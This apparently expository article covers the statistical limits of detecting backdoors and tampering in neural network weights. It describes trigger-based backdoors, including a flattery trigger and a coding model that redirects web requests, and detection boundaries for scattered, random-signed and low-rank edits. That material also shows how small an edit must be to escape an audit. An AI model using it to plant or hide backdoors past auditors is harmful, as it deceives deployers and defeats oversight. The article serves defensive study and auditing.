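# Limits on detecting small tampering in neural network weights

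## What would it mean to detect tampering in a network's weights?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who can edit the weights can change what the program does, and the change may not show on ordinary inputs. Weight tampering means altering the weights deliberately and without authorisation. Computer security researchers study how attackers do this and how auditors might detect it, while results from statistics and cryptography establish limits on how reliably any auditor can succeed.

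The problem is practical because many organisations run networks they did not train. They download a model from a public repository or pay a supplier to adapt one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that no single organisation can fully vet such outside material. This is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and studied hidden malicious behaviour in AI models for several years.

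### Weights, fine-tuning and backdoors

A network's weights are numbers arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by the layer's weight matrices, applies some simple fixed operations and passes the result on. A language model does this to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Even a small language model such as SmolLM2-360M has about 360 million weights, and a single weight seldom has a meaning that a person could check.

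Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. It usually changes a large number of weights by very small amounts. An auditor who has a trusted reference model, usually the base model the supplier started from, can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, entry by entry. The result, called the weight difference, contains every change made during fine-tuning, with any tampering mixed in with the legitimate changes.

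A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present in its input. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) starts with a model fine-tuned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. To make a backdoored version, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one eighth of the training examples and changed the target answers in those examples so that the model learned to agree with the user. The backdoored model answers Quito when the phrase precedes the question about Peru, but still answers Lima to the same question without the phrase.

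The attack success rate of such a model is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires, and its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts and found an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. An owner who checks only clean accuracy would therefore see nothing wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes attacks that degrade a model across the board, which usually show up in standard performance metrics, from backdoors, which do their damage on a small set of targeted inputs. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

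The hidden behaviour can be more harmful than flattery, and the trigger need not be a fixed phrase. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor in a small code-writing model. When given a trigger phrase, the model writes code that sends its web requests to a different host from the one named in the task. In a deployed coding assistant, that could leak data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

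### Detection as a hypothesis test

An auditor who receives a suspect model has to choose between the null hypothesis that nobody tampered with the weights and the alternative that somebody did. A test is any rule for reaching a verdict from what the auditor observes. It can go wrong by flagging a clean model (a false alarm) or passing a tampered one (a miss).

In Bulut's experiment, a script compared the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the base model and wrote a one-page summary, which a large language model read before giving a verdict. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a miss rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 2.2%. The test may be good enough for a single suspicious delivery, but it would produce more false alarms than true detections in a large screening where backdoors are rare. If an auditor screened 1,000 models and 10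 carried this backdoor, the same rates would yield eight or nine true detections and about 22 false alarms. A detector's usefulness is hard to judge from its miss rate alone, yet Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, found that almost all published defences report results on backdoored models only.

Both hypotheses must be specified more fully before anyone can test them. Honest training is random, since it depends on random starting values and the order of the examples, so "nobody tampered" corresponds to a whole distribution of possible weights. This is the null distribution, and choosing the right one is hard. The alternative hypothesis is even harder to specify, because the auditor does not know what the attacker did. Pichler and colleagues prove that when training samples can take infinitely many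 values, any detector that knows the distribution of clean training data exactly but knows nothing about the attacker will do no better than a coin toss against some backdoor for some clean distribution. The theorem allows for detectors that work in particular settings, but it implies that each of them assumes something about the attacker, even if its designers never stated the assumption.

It is also unclear what should count as tampering, because the same change to the weights can be an attack or something the owner ordered. When Bulut altered the written brief to allow the new host, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 models that redirected requests. Reese and colleagues found that models also learn exploitable shortcuts without an attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A test on the weights can establish that a model is unusual in some respect, but not whether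 someone intended it to be or whether the owner agreed.

### A bound on every test

How good could a test be, if its designer knew both distributions? Write P₀ for the distribution of the auditor's observations under the null and P₁ for their distribution under the alternative. The total variation distance between them, TV for short, is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. A test flags a model whenever the observation falls in some region R. Its false alarm rate is then P₀(R) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(R), so that

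false alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (P₁(R) − P₀(R)) ≥ 1 − TV.

The inequality holds because P₁(R) − P₀(R) cannot exceed TV for any region R. No one can improve on the bound, because the likelihood ratio test attains it exactly, as Rigollet and Hütter (2023) prove in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics*. This test flags a model whenever the observation is at least as probable under P₁ as under P₀. Pichler and colleagues state the same limit for the average of the two error rates, which is at least ½ − ½ TV.

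For a numerical case, suppose the auditor can examine just one weight. Across honest training runs its value follows a bell curve, and the attacker has shifted it by one standard deviation of that curve. The standard deviation of the null distribution is the noise scale, the natural unit for the size of an edit. Here TV is 0.38, and so:

- false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − 0.38 = 0.62
- at a 5% false alarm rate, miss rate ≥ 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57

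A coin toss scores 1.00 on the first line, so the auditor has some evidence, but not much. The second line is too optimistic, because the best possible test with 5% false alarms misses 74% of such edits. The sum of the two error rates reaches its minimum of 0.62 only when the auditor accepts 31% false alarms and 31% misses. Total variation constrains only this sum, not each error rate separately. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) sets out this limitation in general form. The bound is therefore optimistic for auditors who screen many models, since they need very few false alarms. With millions of weights instead of one, the outcome depends on how many the attacker moved and how far, and a curve called the detection boundary marks where every test fails.

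The inequality also lets us use a test's error rates to estimate how far apart the clean and backdoored models must be. The error rates of Bulut's test sum to 0.17, so for that backdoor and training method, the total variation distance must be roughly 0.83 or more (this is an estimate because the counts are samples). A failed test doesn't show that the distance is small. Bulut also planted the backdoor in LoRA adapters, small added matrices that modify a model without retraining the rest of it. The language model flagged 0 of 48 when given the weight summary, but 41 when given a page listing how the outputs changed. Since a model's outputs follow from its weights, the evidence was very probably in the weights but missing from the summary.

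The bound does not account for how much computation the best test requires. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls a backdoor statistically undetectable when honest and backdoored models are so close in total variation that no algorithm can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. Goldwasser and colleagues defined a weaker property, computational undetectability, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the models apart, although a slower one might.

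### What the auditor has for comparison

The null distribution has to come from somewhere, and auditors differ greatly in what they hold. Four situations cover most of the literature.

In the first case, the auditor has an exact trusted copy of the model. Every entry of the weight difference should then be zero, so a single non-zero entry shows that the model was altered. Clean and tampered models do not overlap, the total variation distance (TV) is 1, and an ordinary file checksum can detect the change. This case applies to a model altered in storage or in transit. It does not help a customer who ordered a fine-tuned model, since no trusted copy of the finished model exists.

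That customer is usually in the second situation, with a trusted base model and some clean fine-tunes of it. The clean fine-tunes show how much fine-tuning changes the weights without tampering. A handful may be enough. Khilar used five, plus one more as the reference, and Bulut used between 22 and 30. Both had to train these models themselves, which requires computing power and suitable data.

A third kind of auditor has a collection of other models, some clean and some deliberately poisoned, and trains a classifier to separate them. TrojAI made such collections available to researchers and ranked detectors on a public leaderboard. These collections take a lot of work to build. Khilar describes one detector for LoRA adapters that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. The classifier also learns about tampering only from the attacks in its collection, and new attacks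 may not resemble them.

The fourth auditor has only the suspect model. In earlier experiments that Bulut recounts, a language model received pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and picked out the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model by itself, it flagged 2 of 17. Part of the gap comes from the format, since one model in each pair is known to be backdoored and the auditor only has to choose which. Still, most of the auditor's success evidently depended on having two models to compare. Bulut also reports audits of 103 unedited public checkpoints (saved copies of models) by two language models that could inspect the weights and run the checkpoints. One flagged 1 checkpoint and the other flagged 2. But one of the two auditors returned no verdict on 102 of the 103, so its low count is little evidence that it rarely raises false alarms.

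### Four different goals

"Finding a backdoor" can mean at least four things: detecting that tampering occurred, locating the tampered weights, recovering the trigger, or removing the behaviour. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Detecting tampering is less demanding than describing its effect or recovering its trigger. Bulut's language model also described the effect correctly in all 40 of its correct detections, naming the host that the code would contact without access to the trigger phrase. An auditor who recovers the trigger can also detect the tampering, by running the model on the candidate phrase and checking how it behaves. Khilar's method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. For all 14 backdoors whose attacker made no attempt to evade the method, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

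The weights that reveal a backdoor's trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight that the method had read, the attack success rate stayed at 0.97. In another model, whose backdoor had stopped working altogether, the method still ranked a trigger token first. So the method had found a trace of the poisoned training, and the backdoor depended at least partly on other weights.

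Removal is the hardest of the four, and TrojAI took it up only in a second phase, from 2022. Reese and colleagues call it unsolved because the methods the programme tried reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. In Khilar's models, another pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 0.99. An edit to the weights built from the recovered token lowered the average from 1.00 to 0.14 across 17 models, though it failed on some of them. On a separate set of six backdoors, Khilar compared that edit with deleting the recovered token from the prompt before the model reads it, which leaves the weights unchanged. The average attack success rate was 0.05 with deletion and 0.10 with the edit.

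## How faint can scattered edits be before no test can find them?

An auditor who can examine only one weight is unlikely to notice that someone shifted it by one standard deviation of its noise. Across a billion weights, many small shifts add up, which makes tampering easier to detect. But the auditor does not know which weights the attacker changed, and some unaltered weights will look extreme by chance. For edits scattered over unrelated positions, statisticians have worked out exactly how these effects balance, at least when the noise is well behaved.

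Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, trace this question to Dobrushin's work on radiolocation, where a signal appears in one of n channels and the receiver does not know which. Dobrushin found that the signal must get stronger as the number of channels grows to remain detectable. Later work studied signals that appear in a small, unknown fraction of the channels, which is the case that matters for weight tampering.

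### The sparse mixture model

The auditor starts from the weight difference, subtracts the change that honest fine-tuning produces on average, and divides each entry by the noise scale. This gives n standardised differences X₁, …, Xₙ. The model assumes that they are independent and that a clean one follows N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real fine-tuning noise may be neither Gaussian nor independent, so the limits below belong to an idealised case. The attacker shifts a fraction ε of the entries by μ noise standard deviations each:

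- null hypothesis: every Xᵢ follows N(0,1)
- alternative: every Xᵢ follows N(0,1) with probability 1 − ε, and N(μ,1) with probability ε

It is convenient to express both unknowns relative to n, with log meaning the natural logarithm:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n).

The exponent β measures how rare the edits are. The attacker edits about n^(1−β) weights, so β = 1/2 means roughly √n edits and β = 1 means a single one. The number r measures how strong the edits are, on a scale set by √(2 log n). The largest of n clean values lies close to √(2 log n), so an edit with r = 1 is about as large as the most extreme noise. For a billion weights, √(2 log n) is 6.44.

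Whether a test can succeed depends on which side of a curve the pair (β, r) falls. This curve is the detection boundary:

- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1−β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

The statistician Yuri Ingster derived this boundary in *Minimax detection of a signal for l_q^n-balls with l_p^n-balls removed* and companion papers of the 1990s. Donoho and Jin (2004) put the result into the form above in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. If r lies above the curve, the false alarm rate and miss rate of the best test both tend to zero as n grows. If r lies below it, their sum tends to 1 for every test, so no test does better than random guessing in the limit.

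### Where the boundary comes from

The derivation starts from the likelihood ratio, the quantity that the best test uses:

L = ∏ [1 − ε + ε exp(μXᵢ − μ²/2)].

Under the null, L has mean 1. If it also stays close to 1, the two hypotheses predict nearly the same data. The total variation distance TV is half the average of |L − 1|, and a standard inequality bounds that average by a standard deviation:

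TV ≤ ½ √(E₀[L²] − 1),

where E₀ means the average under the null. The second moment E₀[L²] is easy to compute because the factors are independent. Each has mean 1 and variance ε²(e^(μ²) − 1), so

E₀[L²] = [1 + ε²(e^(μ²) − 1)]ⁿ ≤ exp(n ε² e^(μ²)).

Now put in the expressions for ε and μ. Since e^(μ²) = n^(2r), the exponent is

n ε² e^(μ²) = n^(1 − 2β + 2r).

When r is below β − 1/2, this power of n is negative, so the second moment tends to 1 and TV tends to 0. No test can then detect the edits, which proves the impossibility result for the straight part of the boundary.

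For the possible side it is enough to exhibit one test that succeeds. Count the weights whose standardised difference exceeds some cut-off √(2q log n). Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n^(1−q) clean weights lie above it, and this number fluctuates by its square root. The edits add about n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²) more. Dividing the extra count by the fluctuation gives a signal that grows like n to the power

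(1+q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

Donoho and Jin maximize this exponent by choosing q = 4r, which makes it r − (β − 1/2). Counting therefore works whenever r exceeds β − 1/2, so the two halves of the argument give the same threshold. The best cut-off is slightly surprising because q = 4r places it at 2μ, twice the size of the edits. Noise pushes few edited weights that far, but it pushes an even smaller proportion of clean weights there.

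This breaks down once 2μ exceeds √(2 log n), which happens at r = 1/4 and hence, on the boundary, at β = 3/4. Practically no clean weights lie beyond √(2 log n), so raising the cut-off further only loses edited ones. The auditor's best choice is then q = 1, which makes the exponent 1 − β − (1 − √r)². This is positive exactly when r exceeds (1 − √(1−β))², which means there are enough edits for chance to push at least one past √(2 log n).

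The second moment calculation also needs correcting on this stretch. Most of E₀[L²] comes from values near 2μ, and if clean weights never reach 2μ, the average is large only because of events that do not happen in practice. Recomputing it without values above √(2 log n) fixes this. The truncated quantity scales like n to the power 2[1 − β − (1 − √r)²], and this exponent is negative throughout the region below the curve. Cai and Wu avoid the correction by measuring the separation with the Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation and which rare events cannot inflate. On both stretches, a test can succeed when the squared Hellinger distance for one weight is much larger than 1/n, and no test can when it is much smaller.

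So far every edit has had the same size, which suits the attacker. Suppose instead that μ equals √(2r log n) times a bounded random number. Cai and Wu show that the largest value of that number determines the boundary, so mixing in smaller edits does not lower the limit on the large ones. An edit may add spread as well as a shift, so that the altered weights follow N(μ, σ²) with σ² above 1. *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, by Cai, Jeng and Jin, derives the boundary for this case, and its first stretch is (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2). With a billion weights, β = 0.6 and σ² = 1.5, the limit on the shift falls from 2.0 noise standard deviations to 1.4.

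Edits whose sizes follow a bell curve around zero are even easier to detect, because a few of them will be several times the typical size. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) found that tests detect such edits once their standard deviation exceeds √(β/(1−β)) times that of the noise, however large n is. At β = 0.6, the threshold is 1.2 times the noise standard deviation.

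### When the edits are numerous

If the attacker edits more than about √n weights, β is below 1/2 and there are enough edits to affect totals over all the weights. The auditor then does not have to search the extremes.

When all the edits point the same way, the natural statistic is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by √n, which follows N(0,1) for a clean model. Shifting k weights by μ moves the statistic's mean by kμ/√n. The sum test succeeds if kμ/√n tends to infinity, and if it tends to zero, the second moment bound rules out every test. In terms of β, μ must be large compared with n^(β − 1/2), which is a negative power of n, so the smallest detectable shift shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

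An attacker can defeat the sum test by giving the edits random signs, so that they cancel. A chi-square test avoids this cancellation by summing the squares Xᵢ². Without edits, this sum has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), and k edits of size μ in either direction raise it by about kμ². Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that the chi-square test succeeds when kμ²/√n tends to infinity and that no test does when the ratio tends to zero. For detection, μ must now be large compared with n^(β/2 − 1/4), which is a higher threshold than the sum test's, so random signs let the attacker make larger edits undetected.

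To see the sizes involved, let the auditor insist on at most 5% false alarms and 5% misses. A bell-shaped statistic must then move by 3.29 of its standard deviations. For a billion weights:

| Edited weights | Detectable shift, same sign | Detectable shift, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion (all) | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the noise. The last entry depends on the auditor knowing the noise variance to better than about 0.015%, because moving every weight by 0.012 in a random direction increases the variance of the differences by only that much. In *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010) study a related problem, in which the unknown shifts are coefficients of a linear model, and find that not knowing the noise variance can raise the boundary considerably when there are many shifts.

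When β is above 1/2, neither the sum nor the chi-square statistic can reliably detect the edits. Four thousand edits of 2.0 in a billion weights move the standardised sum by only a quarter of a standard deviation and the chi-square statistic by little more than a third. Random signs also stop helping the attacker, since Donoho and Jin report that the detection boundary is the same for edits of unknown sign as for positive ones.

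### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test can detect edits right down to the boundary, but it requires β and r, which an auditor doesn't know. Counting the weights above a cut-off has the same problem, because the best cut-off depends on r. Higher criticism avoids this by trying all the cut-offs and taking the most statistically significant result.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and found 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed standardising the difference between the observed and expected counts, and taking notice only if the score reaches about 2. Here the score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin replaced the score at the fixed 5% level with the maximum score over a range of levels. For weight differences, the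 procedure works as follows.

1. Turn each standardised difference into a p-value, the probability that a clean weight would show a difference at least as large. If the edits may have either sign, ignore the sign of the difference and use the two-sided p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎.
3. For each i up to n/2, compare i/n, the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎, with p₍ᵢ₎ itself, the share that chance would put there, and standardise the gap.
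4. Take the largest standardised gap:

HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

5. Flag the model if HC exceeds a critical value that clean data seldom reach.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor examines 10,000 weights and finds these counts at three of the possible cut-offs:

| p-value below | Expected by chance | Found | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 112 | 1.2 |
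| 0.001 | 10 | 23 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

HC is 4.1 if no other cut-off gives a higher value. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives simulated critical values. For a 5% false alarm rate at this n, the value is a little over 3.2, so the auditor flags the model. No single weight would have justified the flag. With 10,000 weights, the most extreme one would need a p-value below 0.000005 to be flagged on its own at the same false alarm rate, and two p-values under 0.0001 could easily both be above that threshold.

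The critical value of 3.2 is for a slightly modified version that leaves out p-values smaller than 1/n. The original formula divides by nearly zero when the smallest p-value is tiny, so clean data occasionally produce huge scores. At a 1% false alarm rate, its critical value is about 10, compared with 4 for the modified version. The modification does not weaken the test in the large-sample limit, and it helps considerably at ordinary sample sizes. Sorting the p-values takes most of the running time, so the test is practical for a billion weights.

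Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary for β between 1/2 and 1, without requiring knowledge of β or r. To detect denser edits too, an auditor can add a chi-square test and split the permitted false-alarm rate between the two tests, as Arias-Castro and colleagues and Ingster and colleagues both suggest. Higher criticism is also optimal for many other noise distributions, provided that each weight supplies one number. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether the method can be adapted to remain optimal when each observation consists of several numbers.

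Other tests have the same detection boundary as higher criticism. One of them, the Berk–Jones test, replaces the standardised gap with a likelihood-based measure of discrepancy. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reports that it seems to do better than higher criticism in finite samples, though Donoho and Jin preferred higher criticism, their own statistic, in 2004. For an auditor, choosing between these two tests matters less than using either one instead of the more obvious approach of looking at the largest entry.

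The largest-entry test flags a model if its most extreme standardised difference exceeds a cut-off near √(2 log n). It succeeds when r is above (1 − √(1−β))². For β of at least 3/4, this threshold is the detection boundary, so no test does better in the limit. For β below 3/4, the threshold is above the boundary. At β = 0.6, for example, the test requires r above 0.135, while higher criticism requires r above 0.1. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that in this range the smallest p-values mostly come from clean entries, and the evidence of tampering is an excess of moderately small p-values.

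### A billion weights

The boundary implies the following limits for n = 10⁹. The last two columns are calculated for the largest-entry test at exactly this n, assuming a 5% false alarm rate and edits of known sign.

| Edited weights | β | Detection boundary (noise standard deviations) | Miss rate of largest-entry test at the boundary | Shift at which it misses only 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 93% | 3.3 |
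| about 180 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 86% | 4.3 |
| about 8 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 81% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 48% | 8.1 |

The limits depend only weakly on the size of the model. The boundary for a single edit is 5.3 among a million weights and 7.4 among a trillion. The number of edits matters far more, and an attacker who spreads the same effect over more weights can make each change much smaller.

The third column is only a rough guide for a model with a billion weights. The theorem describes the limit as n tends to infinity, and the results depend on powers such as n^0.05, which is only 2.8 when n is a billion. The row with 4,000 edits, for example, lies on a stretch of the boundary where n ε² e^(μ²) equals 1. Ingster's analysis implies that the likelihood ratio there carries about as much information as one weight shifted by one standard deviation, so the best test with 5% false alarms misses about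 74% of the tampered models, compared with 95% for random guessing at the same false-alarm rate.

The attacker must make the edits smaller still to make detection nearly hopeless. The second moment bound holds at every n, and for 4,000 edits of size 1.1 it gives a total variation distance of less than 0.10, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test sum to at least 0.90. Edits of size 3.0 are large enough for higher criticism to detect. About 287 clean weights exceed a cut-off of 5.0 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17, and the edits add about 91 more, or 5.4 standard deviations. The critical value at this n is roughly 3.4, so the auditor will almost certainly flag the model. With edits of size 2.5, the excess is only about 1.5 standard deviations at the best cut-offs, and the test would usually miss it.

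At a billion weights, detection goes gradually from almost impossible at about 1.1 to almost certain at about 3.0, rather than changing abruptly at 2.0 as the theory describes. Higher criticism also has a smaller advantage than one might expect from the theory. It reliably detects 4,000 edits at about 3.0, compared with 3.3 for the largest-entry test.

For very few edits there is an explicit formula. Ingster shows that at a false alarm rate α, the best test misses k edits of size μ with probability close to

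(1 − α) Φ(√(2 log n) − μ)^k,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A single edit of 6.44 puts Φ at one half, and the miss rate at α = 5% is about 48%. The noise carries the edited weight over the ceiling or pulls it back with equal chance. An auditor who wants to miss only one such edit in twenty can count on finding it only at 8.1 and above.

Donoho and Jin themselves warned about slow convergence. They took a case above the boundary, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, and computed the expected excess at the best cut-off. It is 1.6 standard deviations for a million observations and only 2.3 for ten billion, which is less than the 2.5 that the maximum in higher criticism typically reaches on clean data of that size. Higher criticism detects these edits in theory, but no existing network has enough weights for the theory to apply. In their simulation of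 a stronger case, with 1,000 shifts of about 2.04 among a million observations, the clean and altered data were well separated, but the shifts were 250 times as common as in the first row of the table.

Ditzhaus and Janssen (2017), in *Detectability of nonparametric signals*, found that exactly on the boundary the likelihood ratio test has some power but higher criticism has none in the limit, which had been an open question. An auditor who could guess the number and size of the edits would therefore do somewhat better near the boundary with a test built for that guess than with higher criticism, but if the guess is wrong, the test may have no power.

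### Detecting edits and locating them

Flagging a model is of limited use if the auditor cannot tell which weights to inspect or restore. Higher criticism does not identify the edited weights, and near the detection boundary no method could. In the earlier example of 4,000 edits of size 3.0, roughly 380 weights exceed 5.0, and about three quarters of those are clean. The auditor has overwhelming evidence of tampering, but a list of those 380 weights would contain only about 2% of the edits.

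Locating the edits requires larger shifts than detecting them, and how much larger depends on how accurate the recovery must be. *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019) distinguishes exact recovery of the affected positions from approximate recovery, which allows a negligible proportion of errors. The boundary for approximate recovery is r = β. A cut-off of √(2q log n) lets through about n^(1−q) clean weights, which is few compared with the n^(1−β) edits when q is above β. If r is also above β, the auditor can choose q between β and r, so that nearly all the edits clear the cut-off. If r is below β, any cut-off low enough to catch most of the edits also admits far more clean weights than there are edits.

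Exact recovery requires the smallest edited value to exceed the largest clean one. The largest clean value is near √(2 log n). Among k edits, noise lowers the most affected one by about √(2 log k), which equals √(1−β) times √(2 log n). The shift must exceed the sum of these two amounts, so r must exceed (1 + √(1−β))². Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, call this the strong classification boundary. They prove that several familiar procedures recover every edited position above the boundary, and that no threshold method can do so below it, even for many kinds of correlated noise.

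| Edited weights (of a billion) | Detect that edits exist | Locate most of them | Locate all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| about 180 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| about 8 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.5 |

These limits are asymptotic and measured in noise standard deviations. The cautions about finite n apply to all three columns, but the differences between the columns are large. Four thousand edits of 4.0 standard deviations each would be easy to detect, but most of them would be impossible to locate. As edits become rarer, they get harder to detect, but finding all of them gets easier. This is because a smaller group is less likely to include an edit that the noise largely cancels.

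Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where to look. For one weight at a known position, a test with 5% false alarms catches a shift of 2.0 about 64% of the time and a shift of 3.0 about 91% of the time. If the edited weight could be any of a billion, the shift would have to be about 8 to be caught that often. If the auditor can narrow the candidates from a billion to a thousand, the shift that the largest-entry test misses only 5% of the time drops from 8.1 to 5.5. If the auditor knew the positions of all 4,000 edits, averaging over them would reveal a common shift of 0.05.

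## How does the limit move when the edits form a block or a low-rank pattern?

The detection boundary for scattered edits applies when the attacker changes weights at unrelated positions. An attacker who wants a particular change in behaviour can seldom do this, because the weights that produce one behaviour tend to share rows, columns or directions. An auditor can search for such a pattern, so patterned edits have to be fainter than scattered ones to stay hidden. But some searches that would find them are too large to carry out.

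### Why useful edits have structure

A weight matrix W turns inputs x into outputs Wx. Each row produces one output, so an attacker who repurposes one neuron changes a row of the matrix that computes its input, or a column of the matrix applied to its output. An attacker who changes how several neurons respond to several inputs alters a block, which is the set of entries where certain rows cross certain columns.

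Suppose instead that the attacker wants one particular input k to produce an extra output r. The change Δ must satisfy Δk = r, and the smallest such change is rkᵀ/(kᵀk). Every row of this matrix is a multiple of k, so the matrix has rank one. A sum of a few such matrices is a low-rank edit.

ROME, a method for changing single facts in a language model, works on this principle. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Its edit is

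Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where k is the layer's internal representation of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and r is the difference between the output the editor wants and the present one. The matrix C summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives, and its inverse steers the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once, and its edit generally has a rank equal to the number of facts. Both methods were meant for correcting outdated knowledge, but attackers can use the same kind of edit to plant backdoors.

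### Blocks: the sum and the scan

Butucea and Ingster (2013), in *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix*, worked out the limit for blocks. Take a p × q matrix of standardised weight differences, all independent and N(0,1) if the model is clean. The attacker picks s rows and t columns, not necessarily adjacent, and raises each of the st entries where they cross by at least a. An auditor can detect the block, with both error rates tending to zero, if either of two conditions holds:

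- sum test: a²s²t²/(pq) tends to infinity
- scan test: a²st exceeds 2[s log(p/s) + t log(q/t)] by some fixed percentage

The sum test works as it does for scattered edits. The block shifts the test statistic by ast/√(pq), whose square appears in the first condition. The scan test adds up the entries of every possible s × t block, divides each total by √(st) and takes the largest result. The scaled total follows N(0,1) for a clean block and is centred on a√(st) for the edited one. If there are G possible blocks, log G is roughly s log(p/s) + t log(q/t), and the largest of G values from N(0,1) rarely exceeds √(2 log G). The second condition therefore requires the edited block's scaled total to exceed the largest one that chance would produce.

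When a²s²t²/(pq) tends to zero and the scan condition fails by a fixed percentage, no test does better than guessing in the limit. The proof of this result assumes the block is a small part of the matrix in both dimensions and not too elongated.

### 1,024 edits in a 4096 × 4096 matrix

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If an attacker edits 1,024 scattered entries, β = 1 − log 1,024 / log 16,777,216 = 0.583. The boundary is then r = 0.083, which corresponds to edits of √(2 × 0.083 × 16.64) = 1.67 noise standard deviations.

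Now arrange the same 1,024 edits as a 32 × 32 block. The sum moves by only a/4, so at 5% false alarms and 5% misses it would take edits of about 13 standard deviations to detect the block this way. The scan condition gives

a² > 2(32 × log 128 + 32 × log 128) / 1,024 = 0.607,

so the boundary is 0.78, less than half the value for scattered edits. It would be lower still if the auditor knew that the 32 rows and the 32 columns were adjacent. There are only 16.5 million such positions, compared with about 10¹⁶⁰ blocks of arbitrary rows and columns.

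| Arrangement of the 1,024 edits | Detection boundary | Shift for 5% false alarms and at most about 5% misses | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1.7 | 2.8 | higher criticism |
| Any 32 rows and 32 columns | 0.78 | 0.90 | scan over all blocks |
| 32 adjacent rows and columns | 0.14 | 0.23 | scan over positions |

Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the noise, and all edits have the same known sign. The second column of numbers is calculated for this exact matrix size. Adjacency rarely helps in practice, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is usually arbitrary, and an attacker can shuffle them without changing what the network computes.

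Random signs help the attacker here, unlike in the sparse scattered case. Butucea and Ingster replace the entries with their squares and get a second boundary, which for this block is about 1.05 instead of 0.78. They also show that the same-sign boundary stays the same when the noise variance is unknown, as long as no single edit makes up a large part of the total.

The transition from hidden to detectable is much sharper for a block than for scattered edits. At 0.55, the second moment bound implies that any test's two error rates sum to at least 0.92. At 0.90 the scan misses at most 5% of blocks, and at 1.0 it misses fewer than one in a million. Goswami and Mukherjee (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Risks and Phase Transitions in Sparse Submatrix Detection*, derive how fast the errors change on each side of the boundary. Above it, when a² is 1 + δ times its boundary value, the logarithm of the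 total error is about −δ²/(4(1+δ)) times the logarithm of the number of possible blocks. This holds for blocks small enough that the scan is the better test.

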